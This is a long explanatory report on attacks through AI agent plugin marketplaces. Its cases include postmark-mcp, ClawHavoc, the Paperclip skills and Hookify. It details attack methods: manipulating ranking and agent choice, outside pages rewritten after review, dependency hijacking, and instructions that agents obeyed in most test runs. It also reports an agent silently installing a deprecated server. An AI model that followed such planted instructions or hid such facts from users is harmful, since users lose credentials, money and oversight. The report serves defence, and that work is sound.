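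With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of cases. This pairwise win rate compares a skill only with the original, so it doesn't show whether the skill overtook its rivals. When ranked against other skills in their category, the altered skills reached the top ten 80% of the time and the top three 56% of the time. With about 20 skills in each ranking, an average skill would reach the top ten about half the time and the top three about 15%.

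To get these results, the attacker had to try many wordings and see how the registry's model scored them. Additions tuned in the same way on two other models reached the top ten only about 50% of the time, which is no better than average.

Real registries may also consider popularity. Saha and colleagues imitated ClawHub's ranking with this score for skill s and search q:

S(s, q) = S_lex(s, q) + S_vec(s, q) + 0.08 · log(1 + downloads(s))

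S_lex measures how well the words match, and S_vec measures how similar the embeddings are. Because of the logarithm, a skill's first few hundred downloads raise its rank far more than the next few hundred. When the researchers gave the altered skills 579 downloads, an average number for ClawHub, they beat the baseline 74% of the time. A new skill with no downloads won 94% of the time at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the genuine skills had gained downloads by then.

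When a search returns several skills, the agent may choose between them. Saha and colleagues gave an agent pairs of skills that did the same thing, but added one sentence to the description of one skill in each pair. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, told the agent to use it, or claimed that it was actively maintained or trustworthy. In 2,000 trials with each of four models, including GPT-5, the agents chose the altered skill 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

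This experiment measured how agents choose between two otherwise identical skills, so agents might still reject a skill that does the job badly. An attacker can avoid that problem by copying a good skill, since its text is usually public. If staff choose every plugin themselves, the company mostly avoids this risk at installation. But the agent still chooses among the installed skills for each task, and a skill installed for expense receipts could end up handling invoices too if its description is broad enough.

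Plugins also enter companies without anyone searching for them. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the toll-road operator Transurban, describes how engineers there obtain skills. Besides using marketplaces, they copy open-source projects that already contain skill files, and they copy skills between internal projects. The files rarely go through the checks that the company applies to software libraries.

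### Taking over a trusted plugin

An attacker who steals the real publisher's account doesn't need a lookalike plugin. The newsletter uniqueviolation outlines an attack in which someone gets the publisher's password or access token, releases a malicious update that looks like a bug fix, and waits for customers' software to fetch it. The newsletter describes no real case, but a company that checked the plugin's name, publisher and first version would still receive the malicious update.

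A harmful update can also come through a project's normal process for accepting changes. In July 2025, a hacker used a pull request (a proposed code change) to insert an instruction into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant for VS Code. According to Security Boulevard, the instruction was for the agent to wipe the user's files and delete cloud resources. The article describes the result as a "potential system wipe" and doesn't report that any user lost data.

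Noma claims that skills resist harmful updates better than MCP servers do. According to Help Net Security, this is because skills are usually static files that someone has to update by hand, while an MCP server set to use the latest version fetches new code every time the agent loads it. If the invoice reader is an MCP server with that setting, a malicious release could be running on the company's server the same day, whereas a skill would stay unchanged until an employee replaced its folder.

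### A skill that never changed

AIR, another security company, tested this kind of attack on the public. The Hacker News (2026) described the demonstration in June:

1. AIR wrote a skill that offered to build web pages with Stitch, a design tool from Google. It aimed the skill at people without technical training.
2. It submitted the skill to a marketplace project with about 36,000 stars on GitHub, where stars are a rough sign of popularity. The project accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared to have those stars too.
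3. It advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
4. The skill directed the agent to a web page for setup instructions. AIR controlled the page's address, which resembled the name of Google's tool and at first led to Google's genuine documentation.
5. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

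Every scanner that AIR tried had approved the skill. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit of what appears to be the same skill, treated AIR's address as belonging to the tool's real vendor.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed that number, though the method would be just as worrying if the true number were a tenth of that. AIR was launching a marketplace for vetted skills when it published the number, so it had a reason to make the problem look large. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* repeats the number, but Sequoia is an investor in AIR.

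The demonstration shows that Noma's argument applies only to skills that contain all their own instructions. The skill was a static file, and its hash would have been the same before and after the attack. AIR changed the agent's behaviour by changing a page that the file linked to. The Hacker News points out that Anthropic's documentation already warns about skills that fetch outside pages, because the pages can change after a review.

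A skill's files can also change after installation. Vaughan, in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, reports results from SkillHarm, a set of 879 attacks on 71 skills. Attacks succeeded 69.3% of the time when the skill's content changed later, compared with 86.3% when it stayed fixed. Vaughan adds that Codex doesn't check between sessions whether a skill's files have changed.

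A company therefore can't judge how stable a plugin is from its type alone. An MCP server that the company runs itself and fixes to one version may change less than a skill with a single outside link. The invoice reader might have a legitimate reason for such a link, such as checking current tax rates on the publisher's website. Whoever controls that page can write instructions for the agent, and a stranger could take control of it if the publisher lets the domain expire, as Salesforce did in the ForcedLeak case.

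### Steering the agent to a bad dependency

A plugin can also cause harm through the software it gets the agent to install. Programs usually rely on other people's code libraries, called dependencies, and coding agents often install these themselves. *When Your Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* (Abutbul, January 2026) demonstrated an attack on Claude Code that exploited this behavior.

A developer connected Claude Code to an unofficial marketplace and installed a plugin advertised as keeping Python libraries secure and at fixed versions. The developer then asked the agent to add httpx, a library for making web requests, and to show how to use it. The agent used the plugin's skill, which fetched an altered copy of httpx from the attacker's source. The skill also changed the project's dependency list so that later installations would use the altered copy.

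The developer saw only routine installation messages, and the example code worked. Such a library could steal passwords and keys from the program's settings, or watch the requests the program sends. Abutbul showed one successful attack and gave no success rate, so we can't tell from the demonstration how often an agent would notice the unusual source.

Abutbul writes that installations go through the attacker until someone removes the plugin. Even then, the altered list of dependencies stays in the project, so a colleague who has never used the plugin could install the malicious library by building the project.

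The invoice reader could do the same with a library for opening PDFs. A reviewer might find no harmful code in the plugin itself, since that code would be in the library. The reviewer would have to notice that the plugin fetches the library from an unfamiliar source.

### How often agents obey a malicious skill

A written instruction in a skill works only if the agent follows it, unlike ordinary code in an MCP server, which runs regardless of the model's judgment. But agents have good reason to follow instructions in a skill, because giving instructions is what skills are for. Training a model to ignore commands in a supplier's PDF doesn't solve this problem, since skills would be useless if the model ignored their commands too.

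Yang and colleagues measured how readily two coding agents follow malicious skills. They took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library that security teams use to imitate real attacks. Six language models each wrote an innocent-sounding description of every command, for a total of 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a required setup step and also contained ordinary skills, such as one for checking code style.

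The researchers then asked Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3 Flash) and Qwen Code (running Qwen3-Coder-Plus) to build a simple web app. In the same request, they told the agents to look through the project's files, review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps. The software approved every action automatically and stopped each run after 120 seconds.

| Result | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
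| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Exploited, by majority vote of three judging models | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Exploited, after a correction for missed statements of intent | 96.1% | 74.0% |
| Exploited when the command was meant to send data out (corrected) | 95.5% | 38.5% |
| Runs in which the agent recognised the attack | 17 | 95 |

A run counted as "exploited" if the agent said it would run the command or confirmed that it had done so. A separate check found signs that the command had actually run in only one of the 5,629 completed runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and the restricted test environment, which they say cut agents off before commands finished. They may be right, but they also report that 120 seconds had been enough in preliminary runs for agents to run or decline the command. The percentages therefore measure how often agents agreed to run a harmful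 command, not how often they caused damage.

The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than the one for Gemini CLI. The three judging models' individual rates for Qwen were 22%, 72% and 95%. They differed because the agent often mentioned the setup step without clearly committing to it. One researcher labelled a sample of the disputed runs without seeing the models' verdicts, which led to an estimate of 70.9%. That estimate supports the majority vote, but it relies on one person's reading.

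The agents recognised the attack in only 2% of all runs. When Qwen Code didn't comply, it usually didn't mention the step at all, and in 74 runs it skipped the step because the step seemed irrelevant to a web app. A low exploitation rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent is cautious, since the same command might seem relevant to the next request.

An attacker doesn't need a powerful model to write the descriptions. Descriptions written by Llama-3-8B, a small open model, worked about as well as those written by GPT-5 mini.

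Yang and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound because they used only one simple disguise. But their set-up helped the attacker, since the request pointed the agents to the skills and no person had to approve anything. Other agents, including Claude Code and Codex, might behave differently. The results give the purchasing company good reason not to rely on the agent to reject a bad skill, but the company can't use them to predict how often an invoice reader would succeed.

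### What the invoice reader can reach

Suppose the company installed the genuine invoice reader a year ago, and an attacker then releases a malicious update from the publisher's account. The plugin still returns correct invoice fields, so nobody notices a change.

A malicious plugin inherits the permissions of the account it runs under. If the assistant uses one shared account for everything, a plugin that reads invoices can also open the contracts, the mail archive and the ledger, although it needs only the invoice it is processing. Help Net Security describes broad, permanent service accounts as a common mistake, because any successful attack gains all of the account's access. Separating plugins within one agent may also be difficult. Vaughan writes that in Codex, trusted and untrusted plugins have the same permissions if they run in the same session.

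A malicious plugin can steal stored credentials that give the attacker access to systems beyond the server. Programs often keep passwords and access keys in settings files, and any code that can read those files can copy them. The attacker can then log in from elsewhere, even after the company has removed the plugin. *SkillGate* (2026) describes test skills that steal credentials, and others that redirect an agent's tools to the attacker's servers or add backdoors to the code an agent writes.

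The redirection is especially dangerous in a multi-agent system. If the invoice reader can edit the research agent's settings, it can replace the address of the document search tool with one the attacker controls. The research agent, which never loaded the malicious plugin, then sends every employee's question about suppliers to the attacker, who can also choose the answers.

The harm can also spread through software that an agent writes. The finance department might ask a coding agent to write a program that exports invoices every month, and give it the same bundle for its skill on invoice formats. That skill could lead the agent to add a backdoor to the program. Every computer that runs the program would then have the backdoor, including computers with no agent.

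The limits on delegation from the toner payment stop some of these attacks, but not all of them:

| What the malicious invoice reader does | Do the earlier limits stop it? |
|---|---|
| Returns the attacker's account number instead of Halden's | Yes. The payment service takes the number from the supplier register |
| Copies the payment token for one invoice | Mostly. The token expires within five minutes and can pay only that invoice, to the registered account |
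| Copies a permanent key to the payment service | No, unless the service also checks each payment against the register and the employee's approval |
| Reads rival suppliers' contracts directly from the disk | No. The research agent's narrow token is irrelevant because the plugin doesn't use it |
| Changes the address of another agent's tool | No, if the plugin's account can edit that agent's settings |
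| Adds a payment arrow to the graph of permitted calls | No, if the graph is in a file that the plugin can edit |
| Adds a backdoor to the export program | No. The program runs outside the assistant |

The first two attacks fail because the payment service enforces its own rules on another machine, where the invoice reader can't change them. The others work because the plugin can read or write something it doesn't need for reading invoices, or because another agent trusts the plugin's instructions when writing code.

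## Attacks on plugin marketplaces in practice

The malicious invoice reader is hypothetical, but real plugins have done similar things since at least September 2025. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such plugins. These companies usually report downloads or installations, which are easy to count but show only that someone downloaded or installed a plugin, and the same person may be counted several times. A confirmed victim is someone whose data or money the attacker demonstrably took. None of the discoverers' reports on the four main cases gives a number of victims.

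### An email plugin with a hidden recipient

In September 2025, a developer published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry for JavaScript code. It let agents send email through a service called Postmark. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reported that the developer had copied the code from a genuine server of the same name, which Postmark's owner maintains on GitHub. Versions up to 1.0.15 worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the developer a blind copy of every email.

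The attack required nothing unusual from the agent or its user. The agent called the plugin to send a message, and the plugin sent it and returned a success result. Even if the purchasing company's mail agent sent only its one permitted reorder message, such a plugin would copy that message to the plugin's developer. Companies that used the plugin for a wider range of email could have leaked invoices, internal memos and password resets.

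Koi describes postmark-mcp as a tool that developers had come to trust over many versions, and warns that a plugin can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September, only two days later. Users probably trusted the Postmark name more than the developer's short record.

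The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi guessed that 20% of these were in active use, treated them as 300 organisations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. It therefore estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. Only the download figure was measured, and one organisation can download a package many times. The package was also only ten days old when Koi published its report on 25 September, a date given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

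Koi reported the package to npm and contacted the developer, who deleted it without replying. Copies that users had already installed kept working.

### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

ClawHub is the plugin marketplace for OpenClaw, the agent platform from the *AgentWorm* tests. In January 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill there. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* (2026) dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. Four days later, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account.

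Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to belong to a single campaign. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc and disclosed it on 1 February. Koi wrote the report in the voice of an AI agent that had helped with the audit, but a human researcher validated every finding.

A typical skill posed as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a tool for summarising YouTube videos. Others imitated ClawHub's own software or offered to connect an agent to Gmail and Google Drive. The long, professional-looking documentation had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install a helper program first. Windows users had to download it from GitHub, while Mac users had to paste a command into a terminal.

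The helper program was malware. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, chat sessions and the keys developers use to log in to servers. Most of the campaign relied on deceiving people rather than language models, although an agent with permission to run commands might have carried out the same steps.

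Koi also found malicious skills that worked as advertised and needed no fake installation step. Two were search tools for a betting market that gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Another, a weather tool, copied OpenClaw's settings file, which Antiy says holds credentials for paid AI services.

ClawHub removed most of the malicious skills within days and added a reporting feature that hides a skill once three different users have reported it. Antiy considered this necessary but far from sufficient, and called for automated analysis and a dedicated response team. Antiy found that 60 packages from one account were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total.

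The 14,285 downloads are not a count of victims, because one person may have downloaded several of the packages, and the usual form of the attack also required someone to install the fake helper. Nobody has established how many people installed it.

### A skill promoted to other agents

In mid-February, Somalkar and Regalado (2026) of Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, described what they call an agent-to-agent attack chain in *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook*. The attack used Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages for one another. Someone posing as an agent called BobVonNeumann promoted a ClawHub skill there, presented as a marketplace for software services.

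The skill told agents to store the private keys to their owners' cryptocurrency wallets in an unprotected file, buy a worthless token called $BOB, and send payments through the attacker's servers. Its publisher also offered an image-generation skill, which Somalkar and Regalado think was meant to build credibility.

The evidence for the scam itself is fairly good. The instructions are in the skill, and public transaction records show that the wallet that created the token sent 0.25 SOL, a small amount of cryptocurrency, to the wallet used for payments, so one person or group probably controlled both.

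Their evidence that the attack spread between agents is much weaker. In SecurityWeek's *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack*, Regalado claims that the compromise "spread laterally through automated agent collaboration". That would require agents to install the skill and then pass it on, but the published details cover only the skill, the promotion, the servers and the attacker's own wallets. One of the two payment servers was offline, and the other listed no services.

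All the $BOB tokens together were worth about $2,400. Losses could exceed that amount, because anyone with a wallet's private key can empty it. The token dates from December 2024, more than a year before the campaign, so the attacker may have adapted an ordinary cryptocurrency scam for agents. Straiker's case shows that someone tried to recruit agents through a social network, but it doesn't show one agent infecting another, as *AgentWorm*'s laboratory tests did.

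### Why the ClawHub counts differ

SecurityWeek reports that Straiker also examined the 3,505 skills available on ClawHub and found 71 overtly malicious ones. Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub's AI Plugin Ecosystem* covers a warning from SlowMist, a blockchain security company, which put the number of malicious skills at 472. These figures and those from Koi and Antiy describe the same marketplace in early 2026. A dash in the table means the count has no suitable total for comparison.

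| Who counted | Date | What the count covers | Malicious | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | Every skill then listed | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Antiy | 5 February | The marketplace's whole upload history | 1,184 | – | – |
| Koi, update | 16 February | Everything found so far | 824 | – | – |
| Straiker, in SecurityWeek | Published 17 February | Skills available when Straiker collected them | 71 | 3,505 | 2.0% |
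| SlowMist, in Crowdfund Insider | Early 2026 | Skills that SlowMist warned its clients about | 472 | – | – |

Koi's first audit came a day after the largest wave of uploads, before ClawHub had cleaned up. Straiker published its count 16 days later, but its sample may date from early February. Its total of 3,505 skills nearly matches the 3,498 that Antiy counted after the removals, whereas Koi put the marketplace at more than 10,700 skills by 16 February. If Straiker's sample does date from early February, it mostly counted malicious skills that the clean-up had missed.

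Antiy's count of 1,184 malicious skills is the highest because it includes removed skills. Dividing it by the 3,498 skills that remained would be wrong, because most of the malicious ones had been removed. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's claim that over 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub. That would fit a marketplace of about 4,000 skills, but ClawHub had more than 10,700 when Koi's count reached 824.

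The share of malicious skills also depends on the definition used. Straiker put another 73 skills in a separate high-risk group because of problems such as excessive permissions or unchecked dependencies. Under a stricter definition, some of these might have counted as malicious, raising the share to as much as 4.1%.

These counts don't show how many attackers there were, because an attacker can upload the same skill under many names and each copy is counted separately. Antiy traced the 1,184 packages it counted to 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 90% of them. There may have been fewer than 12 attackers, since one person can open several accounts.

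Koi, Antiy, Straiker and SlowMist all sell security products or services, so they benefit when the problem looks large. But Koi published the name of every skill it considered malicious, and Antiy listed the accounts, so others could check much of their work.

### Malicious skills and careless ones

The most alarming percentages mostly describe flawed skills. A malicious skill's author intends to do harm, while a flawed skill's author has made a mistake or included a feature that an attacker could exploit. Snyk (2026), another security company, examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second registry, skills.sh, as of 5 February. It reported these totals:

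| Finding | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one security flaw of any severity | 1,467 | 36.82% |
| At least one critical flaw | 534 | 13.4% |
| Confirmed malicious by human reviewers | 76 | 1.9% |

In its headline, Snyk calls the 1,467 flawed skills "1467 Malicious Payloads", which its own results contradict. It also claims there that 36% of skills contained prompt injection, but its detector found it in only 2.6% of ClawHub skills. The most common problem, in 17.7%, was reading content from outsiders, which even a legitimate skill has to do if it reads web pages. A further 10.9% contained passwords or keys, some of which developers had forgotten to remove before publishing.

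The 76 confirmed cases aren't a full count either. Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), says the researchers didn't have time to review every skill their scanner flagged. It also counts a malicious skill again each time someone republishes it under another name or author. Antiy's total on the same date was more than 15 times as high. The two companies also disagree about individual accounts. Snyk attributes more than 40 malicious skills to a user called zaycv, while Antiy attributes 19.

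Snyk's claim that a skill installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw would be true only if people picked skills at random. Its three detectors for critical flaws found nothing in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, so someone who installs mainly popular skills probably faces a much lower risk. Snyk also reports that these detectors caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills. But reviewers had chosen those skills from the ones the scanner flagged, so the test couldn't measure how many the scanner missed.

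*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) uses a narrower definition, counting a skill as malicious only if its behaviour confirms deliberate abuse rather than carelessness. Among 25,187 skills on one registry, skills.rest, the researchers found 814 suspicious and confirmed 21 as malicious, or about one in 39 of the suspicious skills. *SKILLLITE* reports 157 malicious skills out of 98,380, or 0.16%, for what appears to be the whole study.

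That share is far below Koi's 11.9%, but the registries work differently. Those in the academic study mainly index skills from public code repositories, while ClawHub let attackers upload hundreds of skills directly in a single day. A company can't apply either percentage to a marketplace that neither group examined.

Another reported figure is that 26.1% of 42,447 skills had vulnerabilities. This too refers to flaws, and 42,447 may be the number of skills the researchers collected rather than a smaller number they analysed. Anyone using the percentage should first check it against the original study.

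### What remained after ClawHub added screening

After the February reports, ClawHub began to screen skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs, and with its own tool, ClawScan. Unit 42 then studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that users could still download:

| Skill | What the agent or user did | What the publisher gained |
|---|---|---|
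| Two assistants for TradingView, a site for financial traders | Followed a fake prerequisite to a web page with a command to run | Data stolen from Macs |
| omnicogg, a tool for connecting online services | Ran a hidden download command | Passwords and other data, through Atomic Stealer |
| money-radar, a financial adviser | Recommended products from a list on the publisher's website | Commission on accounts and other products |
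| letssendit, a scheme for launching tokens | Paid cryptocurrency into a shared wallet | A chance to buy the token before everyone else |

The TradingView assistants used the same method as the February campaign, with a new server and different malware. One of them had passed ClawHub's automated audit. The omnicogg skill got past scanners by exploiting a limit on what they examine. It was still available on ClawHub in mid-May, although another security company, JFrog, had publicly identified it as a threat in March.

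The other two skills may be harder for scanners to recognise because they needed no malware. Before answering any financial question, money-radar made the agent fetch a list of about 60 products with links that earned the publisher commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, and users would see the result as the agent's own advice. A skill for comparing toner suppliers could favour Halden in the same way.

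With letssendit, agents pooled their owners' money so that the operator could buy a new token at its lowest price. When the token went on public sale, outside buyers could mistake the agents' activity for real demand and pay more for the token. The operator could then sell at a profit. The potential victims include people who never installed the skill or used an agent.

ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. On 1 June, it announced that NVIDIA would also help with screening. Unit 42 gives no number of victims, and its five examples don't show what proportion of malicious skills the screening missed. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, lists Koi's product among its own, so the Unit 42 and Koi reports aren't commercially independent.

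*MalSkills* (2026), an academic study, provides broader evidence that malicious skills got past screening. The detector it tested flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and human reviewers judged 400 of them malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed skills on three registries that already had security checks, including ClawHub. The registries hadn't yet confirmed the findings when the study was published. The reviewers didn't confirm the other 220 flagged skills, more than a third of the total, so the detector's results need substantial checking.

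### Credential theft through skills.sh

The attack on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel, began with harmless skills. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, someone registered a web domain and GitHub organisation on 2 July 2026 that imitated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. They also copied Paperclip's public code and skills. By 5 July, one of the copied skills had 2,264 installations on skills.sh, and its text was still identical to the original's.

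On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide that told agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. A reviewer who read only those files would have found no harmful command. The guide also steered agents away from Paperclip's real installer by presenting the attacker's version as the only supported one.

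The program searched for 127 files on Mac and Linux computers or 108 on Windows, including login keys for servers, credentials for cloud services and databases, and the settings of coding agents. It sent whatever it found to the attacker. Zenity Labs ran the skills in an isolated environment and observed the server delivering the program and the program collecting credentials.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks and appeared on its list of trending skills. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report, on 2 August.

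By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations across one family of skills. Several of the skills had nearly 300,000 each, so if most users installed the whole family, the total would represent closer to 300,000 installations of the set. The number of people is unknown because Vercel's counters don't identify individual users. The attacker may have made some of the installations, since the fake organisation was only three days old when its first skill passed 2,000.

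An installation didn't always lead to a theft either. Some users installed the skills before 11 July, and an agent might never have needed the setup guide. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people were affected. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* repeats that caution in its text, but it uses the word "victims" in its headline and reports the installations as 1.7 million "downloads".

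Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, announced the research alongside AI Total, a free service that tests skills by running them in isolation (Zenity, 2026).

### Reports since September 2026

In the postmark-mcp and skills.sh cases, the attacker began with a harmless version, but this may not be typical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study by the vendor OX Security, which analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers that OX flagged, 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. A company that only watches for suspicious updates would have had no clean version of these servers for comparison.

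OX also found that 44% of flagged skills contained instructions for agents to send data out, while none ran code automatically during installation. These percentages describe components that OX considered suspicious, not confirmed attacks, but they are consistent with Unit 42's finding that written instructions can be enough for an attack.

Attackers have also continued to imitate popular skills. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes TrojanPony, a campaign that had been running since July. Its operators copied well-known skills and plugins for coding assistants and added words such as "improved" to the names. The copies mostly did what users expected, but on Windows they also installed malware that can steal login details.

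AIR Security, apparently the company behind the fake Stitch skill, found the malware in 487 public code repositories on 26 November 2026. Hundreds of these contained copied skills, and twenty belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen. One infected skill had passed three automated security checks and was still in a public directory when AIR investigated. Someone could have picked up the malware from any of the 487 repositories, but the number of infected computers is unknown.

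## Choosing, pinning and isolating plugins

Before the purchasing company lets an invoice reader onto its server, staff should work through seven steps:

1. **Decide whether the company needs the plugin.** Ordinary software may do the same job.
2. **Verify the publisher.** Find out who controls the account and repository behind the name.
3. **Read the instructions and the code.** Include any scripts, hooks and tool descriptions.
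4. **List everything the plugin fetches while it runs.** A review of the files doesn't cover this content.
5. **Pin the plugin and verify its contents.** Pinning means fixing a plugin to one exact, reviewed version.
6. **Isolate it.** Give it access to the invoice it is reading and nothing else.
7. **Review every update.** Treat each new version as a new plugin.

A company that has time for only one of these should choose isolation, because it limits the damage even if the reviewers missed something.

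### The need and the publisher

If the company's main suppliers can send invoices as structured data, ordinary software can read the amounts. The plugin would then handle only the remaining PDFs, which may not justify the risk of using it.

A person should choose which plugins to install, because agents sometimes install software that nobody maintains. Glow Labs examined sessions in which a coding agent had installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently taken the server's name from its training data, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). Because Glow Labs looked only at these sessions, the 98% doesn't show how often agents choose abandoned servers. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the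 user. Many clients can run a check before the agent executes a command, and the company can use this to block any plugin that isn't on its approved list.

A plugin's familiar name doesn't prove who published a particular release. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared on Open VSX, a marketplace that supplies extensions to Cursor and similar editors. It planted a key that could let the attacker log in to the developer's machine, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Cursor said the release was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. Cursor had no evidence that anyone had tampered with Anthropic's official distribution, so comparing the release with the official copy might have exposed the fake.

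Waiting a few days before installing any new release would also have avoided this one. But the malicious Paperclip skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks, and waiting longer would also delay security fixes.

Red Hat (2026), the software company, suggests spending five minutes on the plugin's repository to check whether a second person reviews changes, whether the publisher issues deliberate releases, and whether a document lists the data the plugin reads and sends. If one person makes every change without review, an attacker needs only that person's account. Red Hat admits that a determined attacker could pass all these checks. The results also go out of date. AIR, the company behind the fake Stitch skill, reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories.

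### Reading the instructions

Reviewers should start with whatever runs automatically, such as hooks. They then have to read the written instructions as carefully as code. Red Hat lists four patterns to look for:

- **Reach:** the plugin reads files that its task doesn't require, or searches widely "for context".
- **Egress:** it sends data out, perhaps under the name of logging or checking for updates.
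- **Priority language:** it tells the agent to do something always, first, or without mentioning it to the user.
- **Framing that lowers scrutiny:** the instruction is in a setup section or a long example that reviewers tend to skim.

Honest plugins contain some of these patterns too, so the reviewer has to ask whether the plugin's purpose justifies each one. Red Hat's example is a skill for checking a project's settings that also reads cloud credentials, supposedly to choose the right profile, although checking a settings file doesn't require credentials. An invoice reader that opens the contracts folder to "confirm the supplier's details" deserves the same suspicion.

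### What automated checks can detect

Automated checks take less staff time than reading, and each kind detects different problems:

| Check | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code scanner | Exposed passwords, dangerous functions and libraries with publicly recorded flaws | Harmful written instructions; flaws without a public record |
| Model-based reviewer | Instructions or code that don't fit the plugin's stated purpose | Harmful instructions that sound like normal practice; text written to mislead the reviewing model |
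| Observed trial run | The files, connections and programs that the plugin uses during the run | Behaviour that waits for a date, a certain customer or an unusual request |

Scanners that look for known flaws find only those that somebody has recorded. In September 2026, the company behind OpenCode, a popular coding agent, fixed a flaw that let a malicious MCP server run code on a developer's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that the company published neither an advisory nor a CVE number, the public identifier that scanners use. Without that number, scanners would not flag a computer still running the old version.

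A model can read the instructions that a code scanner ignores, but it may not recognise an attack. Red Hat describes a test by Pluto Security on Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify passed text from project files to the model, and the testers disguised five harmful instructions as project conventions. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked secrets in response to all five and flagged none as an attack. It was working on a project at the time, so a model whose only task is reviewing plugins might do better.

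A trial run could have exposed the email plugin that secretly copied every message to its developer. The tester would have needed to inspect the outgoing mail, because the agent saw only a success result, and to test version 1.0.16, because earlier versions were harmless.

Independent tests in 2026 found that attackers could defeat plugin scanners. The company should investigate any warning from a scanner but shouldn't treat a clean result as approval.

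### Content that arrives after the review

AIR's Stitch skill became harmful without any change to its files, because it linked to a page that AIR later rewrote. If the invoice reader looks up tax rates on its publisher's website, even careful reviewers can't know how that page will change after the review.

Remote MCP servers have the same problem. Red Hat points out that a server's operator can change what it returns without changing the plugin's repository.

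The company could copy the tax rates into the plugin and pin them with the rest of its contents, but someone must then update them when the law changes. It could also have its own software fetch the rates and pass on only a country code and a percentage. If neither is practical, the page's publisher belongs in the table of who can write to each component.

### How hashes and pins work

A plugin can have a hash just as a document in the store can. With a sound hash function H, nobody can in practice find two different files with the same hash. When the company approves a plugin P, it records h = H(P). Whenever the software later loads a copy P′, it should run the copy only if

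H(P′) = h

The hash doesn't show that the plugin is safe. If the reviewers approved a malicious file, the pin will faithfully preserve it.

Many references that look like pins don't fix the contents. Publishers usually keep their code in Git, a system that stores successive snapshots called commits and identifies each one by a 40-character hash. A company might record any of these:

| Recorded reference | What can still change |
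|---|---|
| Branch, such as "main" | The publisher can add code at any time |
| Tag, such as "v2.1" | The publisher can move the tag to a different commit |
| Version number in the manifest | The publisher can change the files and keep the number |
| Commit hash | Nothing in that snapshot, provided the client checks what it loaded |
| Hash of the whole installed package, with its dependencies | Nothing in the package, provided the company checks the hash before each run |

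JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* warns about branches and tags. JFrog sells a plugin registry, but the warning is correct. The version number instead controls when users receive an update, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code.

According to daily.dev's summary, *The Comforting Lie Of SHA Pinning*, GitHub's automation service doesn't check that a commit hash belongs to the repository named beside it. An attacker could propose a routine-looking update that replaces the hash with one from their own copy of the project. Reviewers should therefore open the new commit and compare its files with the old ones.

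### Plugin4Shell

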